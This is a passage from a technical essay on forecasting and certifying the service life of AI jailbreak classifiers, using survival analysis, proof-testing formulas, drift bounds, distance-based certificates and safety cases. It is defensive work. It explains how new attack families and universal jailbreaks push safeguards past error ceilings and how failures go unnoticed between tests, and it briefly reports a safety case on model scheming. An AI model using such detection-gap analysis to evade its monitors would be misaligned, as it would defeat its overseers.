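A smooth decay curve leaves out sudden failures. A simple model of them assumes that new attack families, each based on a different technique, appear at random and are equally likely to appear in any month. It also assumes that the first new family pushes the component past its ceiling. The component's lifetime then ends when a new family appears or when gradual decay reaches the ceiling, whichever happens first. Its expected lifetime is:

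*E* = μ × (1 − e^(−*T*/μ))

- *E* is the expected lifetime in months.
- μ is the average time between new attack families.
- *T* is the time at which gradual decay alone would reach the ceiling.
- e is the constant 2.718, and e^(−*T*/μ) is the probability that no new family appears before *T*.

The following example assumes that μ is 8 months. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The expected lifetimes are then:

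- **Straight line:** 8 × (1 − e^(−3.06/8)) ≈ 2.5 months
- **Exponential growth:** 8 × (1 − e^(−6.25/8)) ≈ 4.3 months

Other values of μ give these results:

| Average time between new families | Expected lifetime, straight line | Expected lifetime, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 8 months | 2.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 24 months | 2.9 months | 5.5 months |
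| No new families | 3.1 months | 6.3 months |

The shape of the decay curve matters much more if new attack families appear every two years than if they appear every two months. At two months it hardly matters, and the team would learn more by studying how often new attacks appear.

An average can also make a component seem safer than it is. If μ is 8 months, one component in ten would fail within 26 days, whichever decay curve is right. A team that schedules its first check for month two would find out about these failures at least a month late.

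The model is probably too optimistic about older components, because the closer a component's miss rate is to the ceiling, the less traffic from a new attack family it takes to exceed it. The retrained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* missed 91% of AutoDAN's prompts. If a detector misses that share of a new family but only 0.2% of other attacks, the family has to make up about 2% of harmful traffic to raise the overall miss rate to 2%. If the detector already misses 1.5% of other attacks, the family has to make up only about 0.6%.

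Gradual and sudden failures can also have the same cause. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection and then frozen. Malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of malware from these unfamiliar families, compared with 97% to 99% from known ones. Their effect would look like gradual decay if many small families arrived one after another, or like a sudden failure if one large family arrived.

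In the last two months, the frozen classifier missed 3.8% of malware, compared with 0.5% for a version retrained monthly. The frozen classifier's AUC never fell below 0.9986. On a different collection, another classifier missed less than 0.2% of malware throughout a four-month test.

### Survival functions and hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. It describes a lifetime *L* with two functions. The survival function is the probability that a component lasts longer than *t* months:

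*S*(*t*) = P(*L* > *t*)

The hazard is the rate at which the surviving components are failing at time *t*:

*h*(*t*) = −(d*S*/d*t*) / *S*(*t*)

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* compares the hazard to a car's speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change the next.

The expected lifetime is the area under the survival function. In the model with new attack families, the hazard is 1/8 per month, so *S*(*t*) is e^(−*t*/8) until gradual decay reaches the ceiling at time *T*, when *S*(*t*) drops to zero. The expected lifetime is therefore 8 × (1 − e^(−*T*/8)) months.

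A common way to allow for a hazard that changes with age is the Weibull model:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/η)^β)

Here η sets the timescale and β determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant if β is 1 and rises if β is greater than 1. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with a β of 1.5 and an η of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of pumps fail within five years. A Weibull model with β above 1 might suit a safeguard that becomes easier to push past its ceiling as it ages.

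These functions can also turn a classifier's output into a forecast. *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests* (Tinguely, Montes and colleagues, 2019) did this for fusion experiments, where the plasma can suddenly become unstable, an event called a disruption. The classifier estimated whether the plasma was close to a disruption, and its output was used to calculate the probability that the plasma would survive for a given time. In one of the three runs examined, the method could have avoided a false alarm that a simple threshold raised. In another, neither approach gave enough warning.

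### Learning from earlier versions

A team that has deployed several versions of a classifier could estimate the survival function from how long each one lasted. But teams often replace a version before it fails. Its lifetime is then censored, meaning the team knows only that it would have lasted at least as long as it was in service.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate makes use of censored lifetimes. Whenever a version fails, the calculation multiplies the survival estimate by the share of versions that got past that point:

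*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all failure times up to *t*

Here *d* is the number of versions that failed at that time, and *n* is the number that had lasted at least that long. The table shows six invented versions, ordered by time in service.

| Version | Months in service | Outcome | Versions that lasted at least this long | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Exceeded the ceiling | 6 | 5/6 ≈ 83% |
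| B | 3 | Replaced while still fit | 5 | 83% |
| C | 4 | Exceeded the ceiling | 4 | 83% × 3/4 ≈ 63% |
| D | 5 | Replaced while still fit | 3 | 63% |
| E | 6 | Exceeded the ceiling | 2 | 63% × 1/2 ≈ 31% |
| F | 7 | Still in service | 1 | 31% |

The three versions that failed lasted 4.0 months on average. The area under the Kaplan–Meier curve is 5.2 months, even though it counts only the first seven months. The simple average is lower because it leaves out B, D and F, which were still working when last observed. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) describes this problem in factories that replace all their machines on a fixed schedule. The longest-lasting machines are the most likely to still be working on the replacement date, so averaging only the machines that failed underestimates the average lifetime, and the factory may replace its machines too often.

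Six versions are far too few for a precise estimate. The estimated chance of surviving past month four is 63%, but its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 89%.

### When a team replaces a version because it is weakening

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that censoring is unrelated to how soon a version would have failed. That is reasonable if the team replaces its classifier every spring regardless of its condition. But a team that watches the miss rate will tend to replace a version just before the rate reaches the ceiling, which violates the assumption.

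Suppose B and D were each two weeks from failure when the team replaced them, so B would have failed after 3.5 months and D after 5.5. The share of versions surviving would then have been 50% instead of 63% past month four, and 17% instead of 31% past month six. The original estimate was too high because it treated B and D as ordinary working versions.

*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) warns that the bias rises sharply when censoring happens just before the event. It cites research suggesting that, with 30 to 150 subjects, a censoring rate of up to 90% is tolerable if the censoring is uniform. The reason for censoring can therefore matter more than the rate.

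*How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) explains that no statistical test of the lifetimes can confirm or refute the assumption that failure and censoring are independent. The team has to know why it replaced each version, so its records should include the reason and the last measured miss rate.

Under some replacement policies, the simple average of the observed failure times is correct. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) discusses one such case, called random signs censoring. Suppose a maintenance crew notices half of all coming failures in time to prevent them, and is as likely to notice early failures as late ones. The failures it misses are then a fair sample of all failures, so their average lifetime is unbiased.

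A team can keep a copy of a retired classifier and run it on newly labelled items, without letting it block anything, until its miss rate exceeds the ceiling. This gives B and D complete lifetimes instead of censored ones. These lifetimes may still be somewhat too long, because attackers no longer have reason to look for ways past a retired version.

### Why versions are not independent specimens

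An engineer can test 100 pumps of the same design and treat each failure as separate evidence. But versions of a classifier often share training data and a base model, so the same new jailbreak may defeat several of them. Six versions with the same weakness therefore provide less information about expected lifetime than six independent ones.

Unlike identical pumps, the versions also differ from one another. A team usually trains each version on the attacks that the previous one missed, so version F should be stronger than version A. But F may also face more skilled attackers. If lifetimes have risen from two months to seven, the average lifetime of all six versions is a poor forecast for the next one.

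A classifier that a team keeps retraining is closer to one repaired system than to a series of separate specimens, and reliability engineers might treat it that way. NIST uses hazard rates only for the first failures of components that nobody repairs. For repaired systems, it uses the rate at which failures occur. The six versions in the table had three failures in 27 months of service, an average of one every nine months. With so few failures, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 3 to 44 months.

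A team can estimate μ the same way, counting only the failures that new attack families caused. It could also include families that got past other companies' classifiers, but it should count a jailbreak that affects many companies as a single event.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

A lifetime estimate doesn't show how soon the team will find out that a component has failed. Chemical plants have a similar problem with emergency shut-off valves. A valve stuck open looks normal until someone tries to close it, so engineers check it at regular intervals with what they call a proof test.

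The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a simple formula for the share of time that a device spends in an undetected failed state. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets it out in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*:

share of time failed ≈ λ × τ / 2

Here λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. The division by two reflects the fact that a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If a safeguard fails once every eight months, λ is 1/8 per month, and the results are:

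| Test interval | Average time before discovery | Share of time failed | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 6.3% | 23 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 1.4% | 5 |

These figures assume immediate repair. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that add the repair time to half the test interval. If the team needs a week to repair its classifier, the share of time failed rises to 9.1% with monthly tests and 4.3% with weekly ones. With weekly tests, the repair takes twice as long as the average wait for a test to detect the failure.

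The formula also assumes that every test reveals every failure. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption overly optimistic for many applications. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* gives several reasons why tests fall short, including that a real test would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions.

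In an example from HSE, a valve has a failure rate of 0.016 per year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve would fail to close on 3.2% of the occasions when the plant needed it. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects only some kinds of failure, reduces this figure to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would leave it above 1.4%, because the other kinds of failure would still go unnoticed for up to four years.

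Seeded tests of a safeguard are partial tests too, since they contain only attacks that the team knows about. Suppose weekly seeded tests can reveal 60% of failures, and only a full audit every three months reveals the rest. With one failure every eight months, the share of time failed is:

(0.6/8) × 0.23/2 + (0.4/8) × 3/2 ≈ 0.9% + 7.5% = 8.4%

Here 0.23 is the length of a week in months. Running the seeded tests daily would save less than one percentage point, while a monthly audit would save five.

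Slow labels can make the interval longer than the schedule suggests. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about payment systems, complete labels take 120 to 180 days to arrive. A classifier with a three-month lifetime would fail before its first complete set of labels arrived. Based on a simulation, the paper suggests checking some true labels at intervals shorter than about 30 days, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing in other fields.

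### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

HSE limits the formula for valves to devices that a plant needs no more than once a year. Its rule of thumb is that the number of emergencies per test interval should be far below one, because a test is then likely to find a fault before an emergency occurs. The hypothetical service with 12 million requests a month receives 1,200 harmful ones, or about 276 between weekly tests. If a safeguard fails, some of them will almost certainly reach it before the next test.

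The calculation can still estimate the fraction of time a safeguard is below standard. But a much larger fraction of attacks may arrive during that time, because people who discover that a safeguard has failed may tell others and send more harmful requests. This differs from a chemical plant, where a stuck valve does not make an emergency more likely.

With monthly tests, the safeguard spends 6.3% of its time in a failed state. If harmful requests arrived at a constant rate, 6.3% of them would arrive during failures. If attackers sent ten times as many while the safeguard was failing, the share would be:

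(10 × 0.0625) / (10 × 0.0625 + 0.9375) = 40%

Attackers can also influence the failure rate. Unlike a valve, which sticks because of corrosion or wear, a safeguard may fail because hundreds of people are searching for a way past it. A failure rate estimated from a year with few attacks may be far too low after the service becomes a more attractive target.

"Failed" also covers a wider range of outcomes for a safeguard than for a valve. A stuck valve doesn't close at all, but a classifier that is allowed to miss at most 2% of harmful requests has failed whether it misses 3% or 60%. To estimate the harm, the team needs to know how far the miss rate usually rises and how long the failure lasts.

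### Published lifetimes

No published study appears to estimate the service lifetime of an AI safeguard. *JailbreaksOverTime* comes closest, but it measures decay without setting an error ceiling.

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) proposes a system for forecasting the reliability of AI agents. The system combines 20 measurements, such as response delays and tool failures, into a health score from 0 to 100, and predicts the score eight hours ahead. It also includes a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis that multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each measurement. The paper shows survival curves in which agents with higher scores last longer, but labels them a hypothesis.

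The evidence for the framework comes from 15 days of operation with six agent profiles and only two episodes of degradation, which is far too little to estimate survival curves. The best forecasting method correctly predicted the direction of the score's change in 76.8% of cases, but the score fell in the same share of cases, so always predicting a fall would have done equally well. Even if the forecasts worked, they would cover an agent's condition over the next few hours, not a classifier's miss rate over several months.

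*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also uses Kaplan–Meier curves over a short period. It compares how long AI agents go before taking an action that ends an episode of up to 20 steps.

Researchers have published lifetimes or retraining intervals for a few other kinds of classifier:

- **Malicious websites:** *MANTIS* (2025) recommends retraining at least every two weeks, because the decline in precision becomes noticeable after 14 days. Precision was still within three percentage points on average after three weeks. The operators retrain daily because they can afford to.
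- **Phishing pages:** *HTMLPhish* (2019) reports that its classifier needs no retraining for at least two months. Accuracy was 98% on the original data and 93% on newer pages, so this lifetime depends on 93% being good enough.
- **Customers likely to leave a phone company:** *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) gives a lifetime of up to five months before the F1 score falls below its target. This is the only one of the three with an explicit performance threshold, but the model isn't a security filter.

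More often, researchers report a decline without estimating a lifetime. In *Detecting malicious PDF using CNN* (2020), a classifier caught only 36% of malicious files collected five months after the oldest file in its training data. The same classifier could still recognise one malware family eight months after training ended, so a classifier's lifetime can differ greatly between attacks.

*PhishingHook* (2025) tested detectors of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain over nine months and reported Area Under Time scores between 0.79 and 0.89, which can't be converted into lifetimes. The F1 score of a fraud detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Under a strict standard, the detector's lifetime would have been zero, because it would have been unfit from the first day.

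At the other extreme, *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) describes a classifier that was still reasonably accurate across a two-year gap. The published figures range from two weeks to two years, partly because the researchers set different standards for acceptable performance. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) lists "for how long is a model effective?" among the field's unanswered questions.

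### Learning when the rate of drift has a limit

A theoretical approach is to assume a limit on how fast the world can change and work out what follows. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reviews results of this kind. In the basic model, a learner receives labelled items one at a time and keeps updating its classifier. Between one item and the next, the correct label can change for at most a share Δ of all items.

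The best general result says that a learner can keep its error rate at or below ε if Δ is no more than about:

Δ ≈ ε² / *d*

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is by the largest number of items that classifiers of that type can label in every possible combination. Rearranging the formula gives an error rate of about √(*d* × Δ). Quadrupling the drift rate therefore doubles the error rate, and collecting more old data doesn't help. For some common types of classifier, including linear ones, researchers have proved that no learning method can do substantially better.

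Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a more general case in which the items themselves can also change. If the learner uses the most recent *r* items, its extra error is roughly:

√(*d*/*r*) + *r* × Δ

The first part is error from having too little data, and the second is error from using data that is out of date. Suppose *d* is 100 and Δ is one in a million:

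| Recent items used | Error from too little data | Error from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 14.7% | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| 46,000 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 460,000 | 1.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

The formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the error scales. With the best choice of *r*, the error is proportional to the cube root of *d* × Δ, so drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error.

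These calculations require the team to know Δ, which Mazzetto and Upfal say is often unrealistic. Their method doesn't need Δ. It starts with a small number of recent items and keeps doubling it as long as the larger set gives similar results to the smaller one. When the results differ by more than chance would explain, the older items are probably out of date, and the method stops. The method helps a team decide how much past data to use, but it doesn't predict how fast traffic will change next month.

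A limit on drift also gives a minimum lifetime for a component that nobody retrains. If its miss rate starts at 0.2% and rises by at most 0.5 percentage points a month, it will take at least 3.6 months to reach a 2% ceiling. This minimum is a guarantee rather than an estimate, but only as long as the limit on drift holds.

For a safeguard, the limit has to apply to harmful traffic alone. Harmful requests make up 0.01% of all traffic in the hypothetical service, so if up to 0.01% of all traffic could change in a month, every harmful request could change, and the miss rate could go from 0.2% to 100%.

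Any limit that assumes drift happens in small steps also fails when a new family of attacks appears. Hanneke and colleagues' results allow for occasional large jumps, but the learner recovers only after it receives enough correctly labelled items from after the jump. Those are the labels the team is least likely to have when a new jailbreak gets past a safeguard.

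## Certifying a safeguard for a fixed period

A limit on drift can turn an estimate of service lifetime into a certificate, a bound on future error that holds as long as stated assumptions about the shift are true. If a classifier exceeds its error ceiling after three months, a forecast of six months may still have been reasonable and the team unlucky. But if the team had certified the classifier for six months, the failure would mean that an assumption was false or that the sample behind the certificate was unusually favourable. A certificate is therefore useful only to someone who can check its assumptions.

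Mathematicians usually state the assumption as a limit on the distance between the tested data and the new data. The result depends heavily on how they measure that distance.

### A certificate based on Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions overlap. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is:

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = √(1 − Σ √(*P*(*z*) × *Q*(*z*))), summed over all possible items *z*

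The sum inside the formula is the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If *P* and *Q* are identical, the coefficient is 1 and the distance is 0. If they have no items in common, the coefficient is 0 and the distance is 1.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove a bound on a model's average loss for every distribution within a distance ρ of the tested one:

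worst-case loss ≤ *L* + 2*C*√*V* + ρ²(2 − ρ²) × [*M* − *L* − *V*/(*M* − *L*)]

Here *L* and *V* are the mean and variance of the loss on the tested data, *M* is the largest possible loss, and *C* = √(ρ²(1 − ρ²)²(2 − ρ²)).

To bound a miss rate, the team applies the formula to harmful items only, and counts a miss as a loss of 1 and a catch as a loss of 0. With a miss rate *m*, the mean is *m*, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*) and the bracket simplifies to 1 − 2*m*. If the miss rate is known to be 0.2% and the distance is 0.1, the three terms are:

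0.20% + 1.25% + 1.98% ≈ 3.4%

A quick check confirms the answer. If the team sorts all harmful items into just two groups, missed and caught, the distributions can only look more alike, so their coefficient must still be at least 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. With miss rates of 0.2% and 3.43%, it is:

√(0.002 × 0.0343) + √(0.998 × 0.9657) ≈ 0.99

Any higher miss rate would bring the coefficient below 0.99.

The worst case happens if the prompts that already get through arrive 17 times as often. This requires no new attack, and it is roughly what attackers would try to do anyway.

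| Distance | Worst-case miss rate | Share of a wholly new attack that would create this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.4 | 33.6% | 29.4% |

The last column assumes that the new attack's prompts never appeared in the tested traffic and that the mix of other harmful traffic stays the same.

A ceiling of 2% holds only up to a distance of about 0.069. A new attack would reach that distance once it made up 0.9% of harmful traffic, or about 11 of the 1,200 harmful requests that the hypothetical service receives each month. Even a change in the mix of known attacks can exceed it. If harmful traffic consists of two types of attack that don't overlap, and their shares change from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.082. A team that knows the miss rate for each type can calculate the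 effect of that change without a certificate.

The theorem makes few demands on the model. Weber and colleagues treat it as a black box, so the bound works for large neural networks, and they tested it on both image and language models. The conditions are:

- The loss has a known maximum, which is always true of a miss rate.
- The distance isn't too large. For a miss rate, ρ² can be at most 1 − √*m*, which allows distances up to 0.98 when *m* is 0.2%.
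- The new distribution really is within the stated distance of the tested one.

The calculation also assumes that the team knows the true miss rate, but in practice the team estimates it from a sample. Weber and colleagues give a version of the bound for independent samples. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded loss but is loose when misses are rare. With 360 harmful items and 95% confidence, the margin for the average loss alone is about 7 percentage points.

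An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes works better. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* missed roughly one of 360 jailbreaks in its first month, which puts its true miss rate below about 1.3% with 95% confidence. If the starting miss rate is 1.3% instead of 0.2%, the worst case reaches 2% at a distance of 0.019 instead of 0.069. By the rule of three, the team would need to test about 1,500 harmful items without a miss to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

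### A certificate based on Wasserstein distance

Hellinger distance ignores how similar two prompts are. If attackers changed one comma in every prompt, the old and new sets would have no prompts in common and the distance would be 1. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) object to this whole family of measures for that reason in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, and use the Wasserstein distance instead.

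The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that items have to move to turn one distribution into the other, using the arrangement that needs the least movement:

*W*(*P*, *Q*) = minimum over all pairings of the average of *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Each pairing matches items *x* from *P* with items *x*′ from *Q*, and *d* measures how far apart two matched items are. If 90% of prompts stay the same and the other 10% each move by 0.5, the distance is at most 0.05.

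To get a certificate, the operator adds random noise to every input before the classifier sees it. Two similar inputs become hard to tell apart once they are noisy, so the classifier has to treat them in nearly the same way. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, average accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε). For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this is:

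ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 × σ))

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The theorem has these conditions:

- The operator adds the noise in service as well as in testing, and the certificate covers only this noisy version of the classifier.
- Performance on each item is a number between 0 and 1.
- ψ is a concave function (one that never gets steeper) that limits how easily the noisy versions of two inputs can be told apart.
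- The correct labels stay the same. The distance is infinite between items with different labels, so a new policy falls outside the certificate.

If the noisy classifier misses 0.2% of harmful items, a 2% ceiling allows an increase of 1.8 percentage points. Solving erf(ε / (2√2 × σ)) = 0.018 gives ε ≈ 0.045σ, so harmful items can move by an average of less than a twentieth of the noise level. An attack that makes up 1% of harmful traffic would use up this allowance if its prompts were 4.5σ away from the old ones.

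More noise makes the allowance larger but the classifier less accurate. There is no natural way to add a little noise to a word, so an operator would probably add it to the embeddings. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 made a toxic comment classifier no better than guessing. That level would allow an average movement of only 0.0009, in embeddings with a length of 1. A classifier should tolerate noise better if it is trained on noisy data, as Kumar and colleagues' image models were. They certified those models against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, so their results are little evidence of how well the method would work for prompts.

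The guarantee covers deliberate attacks, including ones that change some items a lot and others not at all, as long as the average change stays within ε. Attackers can exceed that limit, and the guarantee doesn't apply if they do.

### Turning distance into months

Neither theorem mentions time. To certify a classifier for a fixed period, the team has to add an assumption about how fast the harmful traffic moves. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a journey in several steps is never shorter than the direct route. If harmful traffic moves by at most *v* each month, it is therefore at most *v* × *t* from its starting point after *t* months, and the certificate lasts for:

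*T* = ρ_max / *v*

Here ρ_max is the largest distance at which the ceiling still holds. These are the periods for a 2% ceiling:

| Assumed maximum speed per month | Miss rate known to be 0.2% | One miss in 360 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 0.02 | 3.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 0.05 | 1.4 months | 0.4 months |

A certificate needs a maximum for how fast jailbreaks can move, but past data gives only a minimum. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. If the shift in jailbreaks caused the whole rise, they moved by at least 0.136, an average of at least 0.015 a month. At 0.015 a month, a certificate would last about four and a half months. But the jailbreaks could have moved much further in ways that did not affect that detector.

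Measuring the speed directly is harder still, because harmful requests are rare. If entirely new attacks replaced every harmful request in the hypothetical service, the distance for harmful traffic would be 1, the maximum, but the distance for all traffic would be only 0.01. A team that monitored all traffic and allowed a distance of 0.069 would conclude that its certificate was still valid.

Forwarding a random sample of passed requests to a reviewer would help, but slowly. A new attack could use up the 0.069 allowance with 11 requests in a month, and a reviewer who saw 5% of passed requests would have a 57% chance of seeing none of those 11.

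The team also can't simply substitute a finite sample for the whole distribution because, as Weber and colleagues point out, any continuous distribution has a Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite sample, even one drawn from it. The team could instead compare the classifier's scores on harmful items, since the scores determine which items it misses. But that would require a representative sample of current harmful requests, which the team could use to count the misses directly.

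A sudden attack can also exceed any limit on the rate of drift that is based on past data. If a new jailbreak grows to 30% of harmful traffic within a week, the distribution of that traffic has shifted by about 0.40, which would take more than three years at 0.01 a month.

These certificates are better suited to shifts that the team controls or can otherwise limit. For example, a company might launch in a new country and cap the number of new accounts so that new users can send at most 1% of all harmful requests. If the miss rate for existing users stays at 0.2%, the overall rate can't exceed about 1.2%, even if the classifier misses every harmful request from new users. This bound is tighter than the Hellinger one because the team knows the old traffic stays the same.

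### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument doesn't need a formula for drift. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The writer of a safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test result, can directly support each one.

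Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase the expected harm above some threshold. The developer gathers the evidence in three steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered.
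2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get those answers. The developer records how long each member takes.
3. A model converts that time into expected harm.

The model in the last step multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. Time spent working on the project raises a novice's chance of success, but time spent getting past safeguards does not. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some novices will give up before then.

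Clymer and colleagues then simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak while the assistant is in service. Risk starts to rise, but a novice's project takes weeks or months, so the annual risk doesn't pass the threshold for three months. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of identifying it, which leaves up to two months to notice it.

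This argument assumes a maximum speed of harm rather than of drift. For some threats that is easier to defend, because an attacker can adopt a new jailbreak in minutes but can't finish a difficult laboratory project that quickly. The developer also keeps testing the safeguards and claims only that risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, renewing the claim as testing continues.

The three months come from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary. Detection could also take longer than two months, for example if only a quarterly audit can reveal the failure. The argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. A monitor for a coding agent has the same problem, because the agent can delete a database in seconds.

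Several supporting claims also rest only on expert assessment, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the risk model is conservative. If either is wrong, the three-month period could be far too long.

### Expiry dates and voiding events

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The safety case had something close to an expiry date. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind extended the argument to the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie the four-month limit to anything measurable.

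The reviewers worried most that the developer would use the period to build abilities that the model lacked according to the safety case, because planning and awareness of its situation make a model more useful as well as better at scheming. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state the model version, deployment and capability levels it covers, and the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or new information about threats.

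The review took six people about a day a week for three months. If they had started on the day DeepMind finished its case, they would have finished with one of the four months left. A short validity period therefore needs a review that is mostly automatic or covers only what has changed.

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owners update from live data. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) traces the idea to its authors' earlier work in aviation, which linked safety monitoring to changes in the safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this link through a set of safety performance indicators. Each indicator belongs to a claim and has limits that the developer sets in advance. After an update, the developer must show that it followed its change procedure, that the new version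 is no worse than the old one, and that the indicators remain within their limits. Every piece of evidence has a date and a version number.

Under aviation guidance quoted in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), applicants should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods so they can check whether their design assumptions still hold.

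Monitoring usually shows only whether a system has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail, according to *CUBICS* (2026). In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Zacchi (2026) proposes a score for confidence in a safety argument. The score rises gradually while the indicators stay within their limits and falls immediately when one doesn't. This suits a safeguard because one working jailbreak can outweigh months of good results. But if an indicator counts only the misses that the team finds, confidence will also rise while an unknown attack gets through, so the indicator has to come from a test that could have revealed the failure.

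### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines covered training and not deployment.

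By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company assesses both the model and its safeguards at each stage. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A review tied to a change of stage works well as a gate, but it doesn't limit how long a safeguard can stay in service. External release is the last stage, so after that this rule alone would never trigger another review.

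Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would stop dangerous models at all. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies press them to approve, and their approval could mean little. The objection is strong against claims about everything a model might do. A claim that one classifier misses less than a stated share of a stated set of requests is much narrower, and a tester can prove it wrong within a day. Someone must still judge whether those requests represent what attackers will send next month.

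### A sample claim

Here is how a team might write such a claim for the request classifier in the ledger, with an error ceiling of 15%. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier misses at most 15% of requests that policy version 7 forbids, and flags at most 0.15% of harmless requests |
| Scope | Guarded model version 4, requests of up to 100,000 tokens in English |
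| Evidence at the start | 120 misses in 1,200 seeded attacks (95% interval 8.4% to 11.8%), and 50 false positives in 50,000 harmless requests (0.07% to 0.13%) |
| Evidence during the period | 300 seeded attacks a week, including newly published ones, and human review of a random sample of passed requests |
| Validity period | 1 to 31 October |
| Voiding events | A new guarded model, policy or threshold; traffic outside the scope; a week without valid test results; a time-uniform lower bound on the miss rate above 15%; a new technique that gets through in most attempts |
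| If the claim lapses | A stricter classifier takes over until the team approves a new claim |

Evidence from the start of October can't show that the classifier will still work on the 31st. The weekly tests cover known attacks, and the random sample may catch others. The expiry date limits the damage if both miss a problem.

Suppose the classifier stops working completely on 1 October and nobody notices. It would normally miss 120 of the month's 1,200 harmful requests, so by the end of the month it would have let through 1,080 more than usual. The extra number would be about 250 with a validity period of one week, and 3,240 with three months. If news of the failure attracted ten times as many harmful requests, the monthly figure would be nearly 12,000. The team can choose the period by deciding how many extra harmful requests it could tolerate, without predicting when the classifier will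 fail. This works only if renewal involves a fuller test than the weekly ones, because otherwise the team would renew a claim that was already false.

The last row of the table matters as much as the dates, because a team with no replacement ready will be under pressure to extend the claim when it lapses instead of switching the classifier off.

### What the rules require

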